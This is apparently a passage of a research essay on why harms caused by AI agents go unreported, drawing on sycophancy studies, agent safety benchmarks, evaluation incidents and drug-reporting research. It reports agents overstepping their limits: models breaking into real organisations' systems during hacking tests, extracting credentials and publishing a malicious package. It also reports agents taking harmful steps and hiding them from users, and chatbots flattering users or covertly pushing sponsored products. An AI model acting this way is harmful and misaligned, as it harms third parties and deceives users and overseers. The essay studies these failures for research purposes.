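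Attention can recover after a break, but lost skill takes longer to rebuild. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It starts from what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a system does more, its operators get less practice and lose track of the situation, so they are least prepared when the system fails. Mitchell and colleagues think the same happens to people who supervise agents. These supervisors gather less evidence themselves, come to rely on shortcuts and approve things by habit. People who use an agent for an unfamiliar task may never acquire the skills to judge its work.

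The argument is plausible, but little of the evidence for it comes from agents. The paper reports no new experiment and relies mostly on research into older automation and chatbots, and on people's accounts of their own experience. Its most direct evidence is a study of experienced developers supervising coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts let errors through, but they don't show that the developers had become worse at finding them. Researchers could only show that by testing people before and after months of supervising agents, and comparing them with people who kept doing the work themselves.

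Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a longer plan. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but not to rule it out. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that simple practice doesn't cure complacency supports Mitchell and colleagues' pessimism more strongly.

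They recommend regular work without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks, and planted errors to reveal when someone's judgement is slipping. Employers could arrange all of this, but nobody organises it for people at home. Lay users risk losing knowledge of their own affairs. For example, someone whose agent has paid the household bills for a year may no longer know what a normal bill looks like.

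## Which harms does the user welcome or never experience?

Even users who check an agent's work carefully would miss some harms, and so would not report them. An agent's advice may please the user while making their judgement worse. Its work may hurt somebody the user never hears from. A recommendation may look good until someone compares it with what the agent offers other people.

### Advice that people like too much

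Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

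They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in such a dispute and read a single reply, either sycophantic or not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

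Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported a gap in rated quality of about 9% in two experiments. The gap is not large, but it favours the sycophantic replies, so ratings are unlikely to expose the problem. A developer that trained its model on such ratings would tend to make the flattery worse. Each participant saw only one kind of reply and, like most users, couldn't compare it with a franker one.

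These experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologised. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel vindicated. This is less of a problem for the imagined disputes, where other people had already judged the participant's side to be wrong.

Users sometimes object to flattery. According to Dai and colleagues, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. But that flattery was extreme, seemed to affect everyone at once and was funny to post about. Milder flattery is easier to tolerate. Most of the experienced agent users surveyed about it had encountered it, but none had mentioned it unprompted. Sycophancy appears in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, in an entry titled *AI Chatbots Reinforce Harmful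 Behaviors and Ignore Commands*, but that entry is based on research findings, not complaints.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a related harm, disempowerment, in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user.

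To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude models read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe", and Anthropic's Clio tool grouped similar cases. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings.

Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 1,300 conversations could severely distort a user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 their value judgements and 1 in 6,000 their actions. A chatbot would severely distort a user's beliefs if, for example, it confirmed their delusion about a government plot. At the measured rate for beliefs, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with this potential.

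Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. So were conversations in which users had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it. Some of these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most still held the belief.

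Ratings were below average when users had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, and later told Claude things like "I regretted it instantly". The lower ratings are partly a result of the method, because the researchers relied on expressions of regret to identify these cases. They also point out that people who regret following Claude's advice may not return to the conversation to say so. Any thumbs-up they gave before sending the message would remain in the data.

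The users who rate conversations may not be typical, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so the ratings don't prove that users liked the disempowering part. But counting thumbs-down would have been a poor way for a company to find this problem.

Relatives and friends may notice the change in someone before that person does. In the kind of scheme Dai and colleagues propose, users' loved ones could also report problems with ChatGPT. But Claude's thumbs buttons are inside the user's conversation, so a worried sister can't press them. She also can't say what Claude told her brother unless he shows her the conversation.

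### Harm to people outside the conversation

Agents also do work that affects people who have never used them. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses 600 office tasks to test whether agents notice a danger to someone else. In one, a colleague's email asks the user to book a spa session for Mei Lin. The session page says that the hot tub is at 40 °C, and Mei's client record says that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. To notice the danger, the agent has to connect the facts on the two pages before it confirms the booking.

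Ten configurations of general-purpose models, from developers such as DeepSeek, took the harmful step in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When the user's instruction included a sentence stating the danger, the range fell to 1.1% to 22.0%. But a user who has handed over the whole task may not know about the danger. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the harmful step in at most 3.6% of runs, partly because they did less of the work. They completed 24% to 84% of the harmless versions of the tasks, while the ten configurations completed at least 91%.

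For two versions of a DeepSeek model, Zhou and colleagues also recorded what the agent told the user. The table leaves out runs that ended in other ways.

| What the agent did | V4.1-Flash without reasoning | V4.1-Flash with reasoning | 1017 build with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the harmful step and told the user nothing | 76.7% | 50.3% | 14.5% |
| Took the harmful step and told the user | 1.3% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
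| Stopped and asked | 15.3% | 32.2% | 52.3% |
| Chose a safe alternative | 5.1% | 6.5% | 9.2% |

The 1017 build caused harm much less often than the other two configurations, but when it did, its users were hardly more likely to hear about it. It told them nothing in about 95% of its harmful runs, compared with 97% and 98% for the others. In at least 81% of its harmful runs, it wrote down the conflict in its reasoning before going ahead. One agent in the study wrote that an MRI scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker and then confirmed the scan. Someone who read that reasoning could discover a harm that the user had no reason to suspect.

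The websites and clients were invented, so these rates may not apply to real offices. With a real booking, Mei might notice the temperature when she arrived, but she would probably blame her colleague or the spa. She wouldn't know an agent had made the booking and would have no conversation in which to press thumbs-down. The buyer outside Matt Robb's building was in much the same position.

Recipients sometimes report a mistake, as in the Alexa case, where the employee who received the couple's private conversation told them about it. But the employee knew the couple, and the recording was obviously not meant to be sent. A stranger who receives a plausible but wrong message has less reason to get in touch. Outsiders can submit cases to the AI Incident Database, but its entries are typically news events, and a bad spa booking is unlikely to be reported in the news.

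### Break-ins that the victims did not notice

A company can keep records of who enters its systems, so it might seem better placed to complain than a spa client. Several accidents in 2026 tested this. Developers measure a model's hacking ability by hiding a piece of information in a simulated network and asking the model to break in and find it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which the test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet and Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. In the most serious case, Claude extracted passwords and other credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

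Anthropic discovered these incidents itself. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and identified all three break-ins within two days. The earliest happened in April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

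An outsider caught part of one incident. Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had installed and run it. The removal protected other people but did not alert Anthropic, which learned of the upload only from its own review in July.

Even that review missed a fourth break-in, which happened in January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

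Testers and journalists revealed other incidents. The UK AI Security Institute reported one from its own testing of a Claude model, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google's Gemini models had entered three companies' servers during a test in May. Google confirmed the details, according to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026). Hugging Face, a victim in OpenAI's case, may be an exception among the victims in having noticed something, because Anthropic says its own case differed from OpenAI's partly in that its victims had noticed nothing.

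None of these tests involved a lay user, and Anthropic had turned off the safeguards it applies to released models, so the incidents don't show how often agents break into companies in everyday use. They do show that organisations can miss serious intrusions by an agent. An organisation that noticed one could write to the developer only if it could work out whose agent was responsible.

### Harm that only a comparison reveals

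When a landlord's AI agent turns down a rental application, the applicant sees one refusal, perhaps with a plausible reason, and the landlord sees a completed task. Neither can tell from one case whether the agent refuses some groups more often than others. Dai and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a bank's algorithm rejects financially healthy Black applicants at a higher rate. A nonprofit could collect reports from many applicants, test for the difference and use the result in a discrimination case.

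A sponsored recommendation is just as hard to judge on its own. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers of eBooks to choose a book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot. Without telling them, the researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books as "sponsored". Participants unaffected by the promotion would therefore have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

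Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any products and, if so, which ones. To get the detection score in the table, they calculated what share of the books each participant named were sponsored, then averaged those shares across participants. Anyone who had noticed no favouritism scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
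|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Most participants did not suspect any bias. Only 22.3% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot without labels reported any, as did 14.6% of those whose chatbot hid its intent. Those who reported bias were usually right about which books the chatbot had promoted. Salvi and colleagues learned this only by asking, and shoppers at home are not asked. In an earlier experiment, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), most participants noticed brands in a chatbot's answers, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One said the chatbot seemed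 to be "just giving suggestions".

Even a suspicious user may be unable to tell whether the promotion changed their choice. When the chatbot hid its intent, about 41% of participants chose a sponsored book, compared with about 20% expected by chance. Roughly half of those who chose one would probably have done so without the promotion, but nobody could tell which participants these were.

Users can make some of the comparison themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that most of 23 leading models, when nudged, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. The most effective short request a user could add cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero across two OpenAI models. As the title suggests, the remedy is to ask for a table, which would put the two prices side by side. But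 users have to think of asking, and a table helps less when the sponsored product is worse in a way the table doesn't show.

Rival sellers have a stronger motive to complain than shoppers, since they lose the sales. But they might see their sales fall without knowing why, and Salvi and colleagues note that such systems are hard to audit without access to their instructions and logs. A rival or a consumer group could give an assistant the same request many times and count what it recommends. A complaint channel that takes one customer's bad experience at a time has no obvious way to accept such evidence.

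### Is it a harm if the user endorses it?

Some of these cases may not seem like harms. If an adult likes an answer, acts on it and stands by the result, a researcher would be presumptuous to insist that something went wrong. Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They judge disempowerment by the person's own values, and they warn that an AI that replaced a user's values with its own, even with good intentions, could also disempower them. By their definition, someone who willingly defers to Claude isn't disempowered if their beliefs remain accurate and the results fit their values.

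Salvi and colleagues tested the objection directly. Participants could keep the book they had chosen or take $1, and roughly a third kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again. Among participants who had used a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points. Most of those who had kept their book still wanted it, so the objection seems right about them. But about one in seven gave it up, which suggests that their satisfaction had depended on not knowing which books were sponsored. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were probably no worse than the rest, and more people would presumably change their minds about a sponsored flight at twice the price.

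The objection is weaker when approval depends on a false belief that the agent encouraged. Someone who cuts off their family because Claude agreed that the family was spying on them may be grateful to Claude. But the family wasn't spying, so by the user's own standards, the user has lost something valuable for nothing.

A user also cannot approve a harm on someone else's behalf. A person who feels vindicated by a chatbot may be happier, while the friend they wronged never gets an apology. Mei Lin's colleague may be delighted at how quickly the agent booked the spa session, even though the water is too hot for Mei Lin.

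## How many people who notice a harm report it?

No study seems to have measured how often users report the harm they notice an AI agent doing. The closest well-studied comparison is the reporting of drug side effects. Drug trials miss some side effects that appear only when many people take a drug in everyday life, so regulators rely on doctors, pharmacists, patients and others to report them.

### Drug side effects

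An adverse drug reaction is a harmful, unintended reaction to a drug at a normal dose. To estimate how many go unreported, researchers need a second count that doesn't depend on anyone deciding to report. They search intensively for reactions in a group of patients, for example by going through medical records, and check how many of those reactions reached the reporting system:

under-reporting rate = 1 − (reactions reported ÷ reactions found by the search)

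*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) estimates what share of the drug reactions found by a search had not been reported to the regulator. Across 37 studies in 12 countries, the median was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82% and 98%. In 19 studies that looked for a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was 85%. Five studies of general practice put under-reporting at 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in five hospital studies it was 95% even for the serious ones.

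These figures reflect more than the decision to report, because they also count any reactions that a doctor overlooked or blamed on the patient's illness. The 6% that were reported had passed three of the four steps in the capture rate: someone noticed the reaction, blamed the drug and reported it. If doctors noticed 40% of reactions and blamed the drug for 70% of those, as in the invented example for agents, they would have to report about 21% of the reactions they recognised to produce an overall rate of 6%. We can't tell from the 94% alone how many of the missing reactions were recognised but not reported.

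The figures also describe trained people. In *Factors affecting patient reporting of adverse drug reactions*, Al Dweik, Stacey and colleagues (2017) estimate that 95% of health professionals don't report, and note that there is no such estimate for patients. Lay users of agents have less training than doctors and no professional duty to report, but they have the advantage of reporting harm that happened to them.

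### Do people report the worst harms?

Vaccine data show more clearly how reporting varies with severity. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System* (Miller, McNeil and colleagues, 2020) compares reports to the US system with medical records from several large healthcare organisations. For example, the records showed 5.14 cases of anaphylaxis (a dangerous allergic reaction) per million doses of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, while the reporting system received 1.31 per million, or about 25% of cases. The table also includes earlier estimates that the paper cites.

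| Event | Vaccine | Share of cases reported |
|---|---|---|
| Paralytic polio | Oral polio | 68% |
| Intussusception (a bowel blockage) | Rotavirus | 47% |
| Anaphylaxis | 2009 H1N1 pandemic flu | 76% |
| Anaphylaxis | Six other vaccines | 13–27% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome (a nerve disorder) | Human papillomavirus | 64% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome | 2012–13 seasonal flu | 12% |
| Rash | Measles, mumps and rubella | Under 1% |

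Some of these estimates are fragile. The 64% is based on a single case of Guillain-Barré syndrome in medical records, and a second case would have halved the estimate. But *The reporting sensitivities of two passive surveillance systems for vaccine adverse events* (Rosenthal and Chen, 1995) estimated the figures for polio and rash in the same way, and the gap between them is too large to be a product of the method.

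People reported 76% of anaphylaxis cases after the pandemic flu vaccine but only 13% after ordinary flu vaccines. Miller and colleagues suggest that publicity might explain the difference, which severity can't. During the pandemic, US health authorities printed information about the reporting system on immunisation cards and encouraged neurologists to use it. Among men aged 17 to 44 who had the pandemic vaccine, the system received reports of an estimated 55% of Guillain-Barré cases in the military, which has its own reporting policy, but only 15% among civilians. Those figures come from five and eight reports, so the true gap could be much smaller.

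More recent vaccines show a similar pattern. In the Spanish region of Valencia, doctors and others reported about 28% of Guillain-Barré cases that followed COVID-19 vaccination, according to *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection* (2026). The share varied greatly by vaccine type, perhaps because one type had already caused public alarm over blood clots.

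The effect of severity may not carry over to agents. Paralysis is serious and obvious, but the experienced users whom Mittal and colleagues surveyed expected more serious agent failures to be harder to notice. Even when an illness is visible, the person who sees it may not know the cause. Miller and colleagues point out that the specialists who treat Guillain-Barré syndrome don't usually give vaccines and may not know that a patient recently had one.

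### Why health professionals stay silent

In 1976 the British physician William Inman proposed a list of reasons why doctors don't report side effects, and the list became known as the "seven deadly sins". *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) used an expanded version of the list to sort the findings of 65 studies. The table gives some of the reasons, with the share of studies that found each one and the average share of respondents in those studies who gave it.

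| Reason for not reporting | Studies | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what, how or where to report | 86% | 38% |
| Lack of time or interest, or forgetting | 85% | 33% |
| Belief that drugs on the market are safe and their serious effects already known | 46% | 29% |
| Fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
| Belief that nobody can be sure the drug was to blame | 34% | 34% |
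| No form to hand | 34% | 37% |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |
| Belief that one case adds nothing | 28% | 24% |
| No feedback on earlier reports | 9% | 29% |

Lack of feedback mattered to 29% of respondents in the six studies that mentioned it, but it looks unimportant in the first column because so few studies did. Other studies may have missed it because they didn't ask. Similarly, missing forms were about as common a reason as ignorance in the studies that recorded them.

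All of this is self-reported, and professionals may prefer to say that they were busy than that they didn't care. None of the 65 studies described the people who didn't respond, who may well be the same people who don't report harms. García-Abeijon and colleagues found little change since their previous review in 2009. They consider the main causes modifiable, but the lack of progress suggests that modifying them is difficult.

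### What happens when patients can report?

The most common reason patients don't report drug reactions is that they don't know they can. In seven surveys that Al Dweik and colleagues reviewed, about 75% of participants were unaware of the reporting system. Others didn't know whether they or their doctor should report. In five studies, patients saw no point in reporting a reaction that would end when they stopped taking the drug. Some patients in Uganda feared that their doctors would disapprove.

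Those who did report mostly wanted to spare other people the same experience. Many also wanted a reply, and the Dutch authority sends a personal response to each report. In two British surveys, 62% and 86% of respondents thought that only serious reactions were worth reporting. This is sensible for each patient, but a regulator could miss a mild reaction that affects many people.

People's willingness to report a harm is a poor guide to whether they do. *Strengthening pharmacovigilance through patient reporting* (Aslam, Abdul Majid and colleagues, 2026) describes a South Korean survey of 1,000 consumers in which 59.2% said they were willing to report an adverse drug reaction but only 3.4% had ever done so. In Jordan, 70.3% thought that reactions should be reported, but 8.1% had reported one to the national centre. The 3.4% and 8.1% figures are not true reporting rates, because some participants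 had presumably never had a reaction, but the gaps are too wide for that to be the whole explanation.

Many patients who have a reaction do tell someone. In a Kenyan study in the same review, 87.3% told a healthcare provider, and in Lebanon 70.5% told their physician. But the regulator may still not learn of a reaction that a patient reported promptly, because the doctor doesn't pass the report on.

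The UK began to accept reports of suspected adverse drug reactions directly from patients in October 2005, through its Yellow Card Scheme. *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Avery, Anderson and colleagues, 2011) examined the first two years, in which patients sent 5,180 of the 26,129 reports (19.8%). Only 10.6% of the combinations of drug and reaction appeared in both patients' and professionals' reports. About 58% of each group's reports included a reaction that the regulator classed as serious. Patients' reports were longer, with a median of 45 words against 15 for professionals, and were about four times as likely to describe how the reaction had affected the patient.

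Avery and colleagues then tested whether patients' reports helped reveal new problems. They looked for statistical signals, which arise when people report a reaction unusually often for one drug compared with the other drugs in the database. Combining patients' and professionals' reports produced 508 signals that neither set had produced alone. But 186 signals from the professionals' reports disappeared, because adding reports changes the rate against which each drug is compared. For serious reactions missing from the official product information, the combined data produced 47 signals and lost eight.

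A signal is a reason to investigate and may turn out to be a false lead. Avery and colleagues didn't trace whether the regulator had acted on any signal from patients, and they made this their first priority for further research. Patients also took longer to report than professionals, with a median delay of 104 days compared with 28, although most of the patients' reports lacked the dates needed to calculate it. More than three years after the scheme opened to patients, only 8.5% of the 2,028 adults in a national survey had heard of it.

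### Can anyone raise the reporting rate?

The best evidence is again about professionals. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) is a review of 15 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. In five randomised trials in Portugal and Spain, researchers taught doctors or pharmacists about reporting and gave them a reminder card and a form. The number of reports these professionals made roughly tripled, as did the number about serious reactions. In two of the trials, reports about new drugs rose almost ninefold. Shalviri and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low, partly because the results varied greatly between trials.

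If reporting tripled from 6% to 18% of reactions, the system would still miss 82%. The improvement also may not last, since García-Abeijon and colleagues cite several studies in which the effect of training faded.

Evidence that making reporting easier leads to more reports is limited. In one study, adding questions about drug reactions to hospital discharge forms doubled the number of reports. But Shalviri and colleagues could not tell whether adding a link to the reporting form in electronic patient records made any difference, because the evidence was too poor. That link is the closest medical equivalent of a report button in an agent's app.

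None of the 15 studies counted false reports, so if a campaign tripled the number of reports, we can't tell how many of the extra ones were mistaken. In the five trials, though, reports in which the drug very likely caused the harm rose about two and a half times, so not all of the extra reports were mistaken.

Efforts to get more patients to report have had mixed results. In one study that Aslam and colleagues include, a campaign in Scottish pharmacies produced no statistically significant change in the number of patient reports. In Pakistan, leaflets and counselling from pharmacists raised the share of patients who intended to report from 57.2% to 99.3%. The Scottish result is probably more informative because the study counted reports, and intention differed from action in South Korea.

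### Unhappy customers

Agents are also consumer products, and people complain about products more often than they report side effects. Three surveys for the US Federal Trade Commission asked victims of consumer fraud whom they had told. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, found that in about 45% of cases they had complained to someone other than family and friends. They usually went to someone involved in the transaction:

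| Who received the complaint | Share of victims |
|---|---|
| Seller or manufacturer | 30% |
| Bank, credit card company or other payment service | About 12% |
| Better Business Bureau (a private complaints organisation) | Just over 2% |
| Any government body | Under 3% |

More than half of the victims who went to the government went to local police or a local consumer agency. Fewer than 1% of all victims complained to a state or federal authority.

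Victims complained most when the problem was obvious. Of those billed for something they never agreed to buy, 61% complained, as did 58% of those who paid for something that never arrived. Less than 20% of victims of fraudulent computer repairs complained. People who can't repair a computer may doubt their own judgement about whether a repair was done properly, and lay users will often be in the same position when judging an agent's work.

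These rates aren't directly comparable with those for drugs. The drug studies include reactions that nobody recognised, whereas a survey can only count frauds that people can describe, so it leaves out most of those they never noticed. The 45% is therefore closer to the share of recognised harms that people report, which is what this stage of the capture rate requires. The rate also depends on who counts as the recipient. For the same victims, it was 45% for complaints to anyone outside the family, 30% for complaints to the seller and less than 1% for complaints to a higher-level authority.

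British buyers also often stay silent. In the National Centre for Social Research's *Consumer Detriment Survey 2024*, buyers asked for nothing in 4,374 of the 9,276 problems for which the survey recorded whether they asked (47%, not weighted to match the population). Among problems where the buyer neither asked for nor received anything, 27% had a clearly negative effect on the household's finances and 25% on the buyer's mental health. A company can't assume that customers who stay silent have only minor problems.

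Consumer Scotland, a public body that represents consumers, gives a higher figure. It says eight in 10 consumers who had a problem took action, though only half of those got a satisfactory result. "Action" presumably covers more than asking the seller for something. Consumer Scotland also warns that the groups most likely to have problems are often the least likely to act on them, which it found in particular for people with limiting health conditions.

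In the United States, more educated fraud victims were more likely to complain. Raval found in *What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior* that people who complain to US agencies differ substantially from those who don't, which can change the kinds of problems officials see. An AI agent that works badly for people with little education could therefore draw fewer complaints than one that causes minor problems for graduates.

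### A rough estimate for chatbots

A chatbot's developer can estimate the number of harmful conversations without relying on complaints, because it can examine conversations whether or not anyone complains. Sharma and colleagues, for example, estimated that about 1 in 1,300 Claude conversations could severely distort a user's beliefs. Dividing the number of complaints about such conversations by their estimated total would give something like a reporting rate for chatbots.

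A ratio of complaints to potentially harmful conversations would be very rough. Some users in those conversations will have come to no harm, and one person may have many such conversations but complain only once. Small errors in classifying conversations also matter when the harm is rare. If the model that rated the conversations wrongly flagged only one in 2,000 harmless conversations, about two-thirds of the severe cases it counted would be mistakes. And many people whose beliefs a chatbot had distorted would see nothing to complain about, so a low ratio wouldn't show that they had noticed a harm and not reported it.

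Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission would be a particularly small part of the total. If people harmed by a chatbot behaved like Anderson's fraud victims, 300 complaints to the commission would imply more than 30,000 people harmed. The real ratio of people harmed to complaints could be higher, because someone who has lost money to a fraudster has a clearer reason to contact a consumer agency than someone whom a chatbot has misled. It could also be lower if news coverage had prompted people to complain, as it may have done with vaccines. Dividing the number of complaints by a reporting rate from another field is therefore not enough to estimate how many people were harmed.

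Ratings inside the app are much easier to give, and the developer knows exactly how many conversations received a thumbs-down. But the share of conversations with a rating isn't a reporting rate either, because most conversations presumably go well enough that their users have nothing to report. To calculate a reporting rate, the developer would have to divide by the number of conversations in which the user noticed something wrong, which it doesn't know. A thumbs-down alone is also rarely a usable complaint, because the developer can't tell from it whether the agent deleted a file or was too chatty.

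### Which of these obstacles apply to agents?

Agent platforms could avoid some of the obstacles that keep people from reporting drug reactions. If the app had a report button next to each action, users wouldn't need to find a form or learn which authority to contact. The platform can also record what the agent did and attach it to the report, so users wouldn't need to remember the details. A patient who takes 104 days to report a reaction may have forgotten the dose, but a platform can still have the exact message an agent sent after that long.

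Records would also reduce doubt about the cause. A doctor often can't be sure whether a drug or an illness caused a symptom, but a platform can check whether the agent or the user placed an order. It is harder to establish whether the user authorised the order, which was the point in dispute with Muse. Users who approved something without reading it may blame themselves or fear looking foolish, much like doctors who have only a suspicion.

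Users will still lack time and interest. A button makes reporting easier, but the user still gains little from it. People may also be less inclined to report a harm if they assume that the company records everything and so already knows about it, similar to the belief among health professionals that a drug's serious effects are already known.

Patients often don't report reactions that have ended, and this obstacle could be worse with agents, which can fix many of their own mistakes within seconds. A user whose agent has booked the wrong train will probably tell the agent, get a new ticket and forget about it. Like a patient who tells only the doctor, this user has complained, but the complaint reaches the developer only if somebody looks for it in the transcript.

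Lay users seldom have reason to fear a lawsuit. Fear could matter more for people who use an agent at work, where reporting a harm might mean exposing their own mistake or criticising a tool their manager chose. People outside the conversation gain least from a better app. They probably wouldn't know that they could report a harm, just as most of the British public don't know that they can report one through the Yellow Card Scheme.

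A platform can also ask every user directly, which drug regulators can rarely do. Some patients reported reactions because a pharmacist suggested it, and nearly half of those who used the Yellow Card Scheme had learned about it from a pharmacy. An agent's app could ask a day after a purchase whether the right item arrived. But if it asked after every task, users would probably start dismissing the question without reading it, as many already do with permission requests.

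## Why do people at work keep quiet about problems they have seen?

People who use agents at work have more to fear from complaining than people who use them at home, and research on other workplace problems suggests that many will keep quiet. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) gave that name to employees' widespread withholding of information about potential problems.

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees who were studying part-time for an MBA. Of these, 34 (85%) had at least once felt unable to tell a boss about an issue they thought was important. Only about half were generally comfortable speaking up. The subjects they most often avoided were the performance of a colleague or boss (15 people) and problems with how the organisation worked (14). A complaint about an AI agent could involve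 both if the boss had chosen the agent.

| Reason for keeping quiet | People who gave it (of 40) |
|---|---|
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 12 |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 11 |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 10 |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 9 |
| Worry about upsetting or harming someone else | 8 |

Many people gave more than one reason, and 13 also mentioned their own inexperience or junior position. The sample was small and fairly young, and the study relied on people's memories. Milliken and colleagues suspect that MBA students like to think of themselves as people who speak up, so the 85% may be too low. That figure is the share of people who had kept quiet about at least one problem. Someone who had raised 50 problems and kept quiet about one would still count among the 34, so the figure doesn't show what share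 of problems go unreported.

### How silence spreads

In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken trace organisational silence to managers' fear of criticism and to three unstated beliefs that managers often hold: that employees are self-interested and can't be trusted, that top management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation and dissent should be avoided. Managers who think like this rarely ask for criticism and tend to dismiss it when it comes.

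Employees work out together what is safe to say, often from thin evidence. If someone raises an objection and later misses a promotion, colleagues may conclude that the objection was the reason and spread the story. Employees who feel shut out may also become less committed, which seems to confirm their managers' low opinion of them. A whole team can know about an error without the manager finding out. In the interviews, 26 of the 34 people who had kept quiet believed that their colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it.

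Without criticism, errors persist and may grow. Managers may not realise they lack information and take the silence to mean that everyone agrees and all is well.

A firm whose targets depend on a rollout of agents is especially likely to make this mistake. Morrison and Milliken note that when employees object to a planned change, managers may assume the employees feel threatened by it or don't understand it. With agents, the assumption that workers feel threatened will often be partly true, because their jobs may be at risk. But a worker can be worried about their job and also be right that the agent is sending customers the wrong refunds. If the firm has told everyone to use the agent, usage will rise whether or not the agent works, and a manager who sees high usage and no complaints will probably report a success.

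This account of how silence develops is a theory built on earlier research, not the result of a test. The interviews fit the theory, but two of the researchers who proposed it also conducted them. Interviews with 40 people from many different firms also can't show how silence spreads within a single firm.

### Fear and futility

Fear is the expectation that speaking up will do the speaker harm, and futility is the belief that it will change nothing. Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to a weighing of expected costs and benefits. In simple terms, a worker gains by reporting a problem when:

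chance of a fix × value of the fix to the worker > chance of a penalty × cost of the penalty + effort of reporting

Suppose a fix would be worth $100 to a worker, who sees a 5% chance of getting it and a 2% chance that complaining will cost them a $5,000 bonus. Reporting takes $10 worth of time. The expected benefit is $5 and the expected cost is $110. If the employer removes all risk of a penalty, the cost falls to $10, which is still more than the benefit. If the employer instead raises the chance of a fix to 50%, the benefit rises to $50, but the cost is still $110. Reporting is worthwhile only if the employer makes both changes. An anonymous hotline might remove the fear of a penalty without convincing workers that reporting will lead to a fix, particularly if nobody can reply to the caller.

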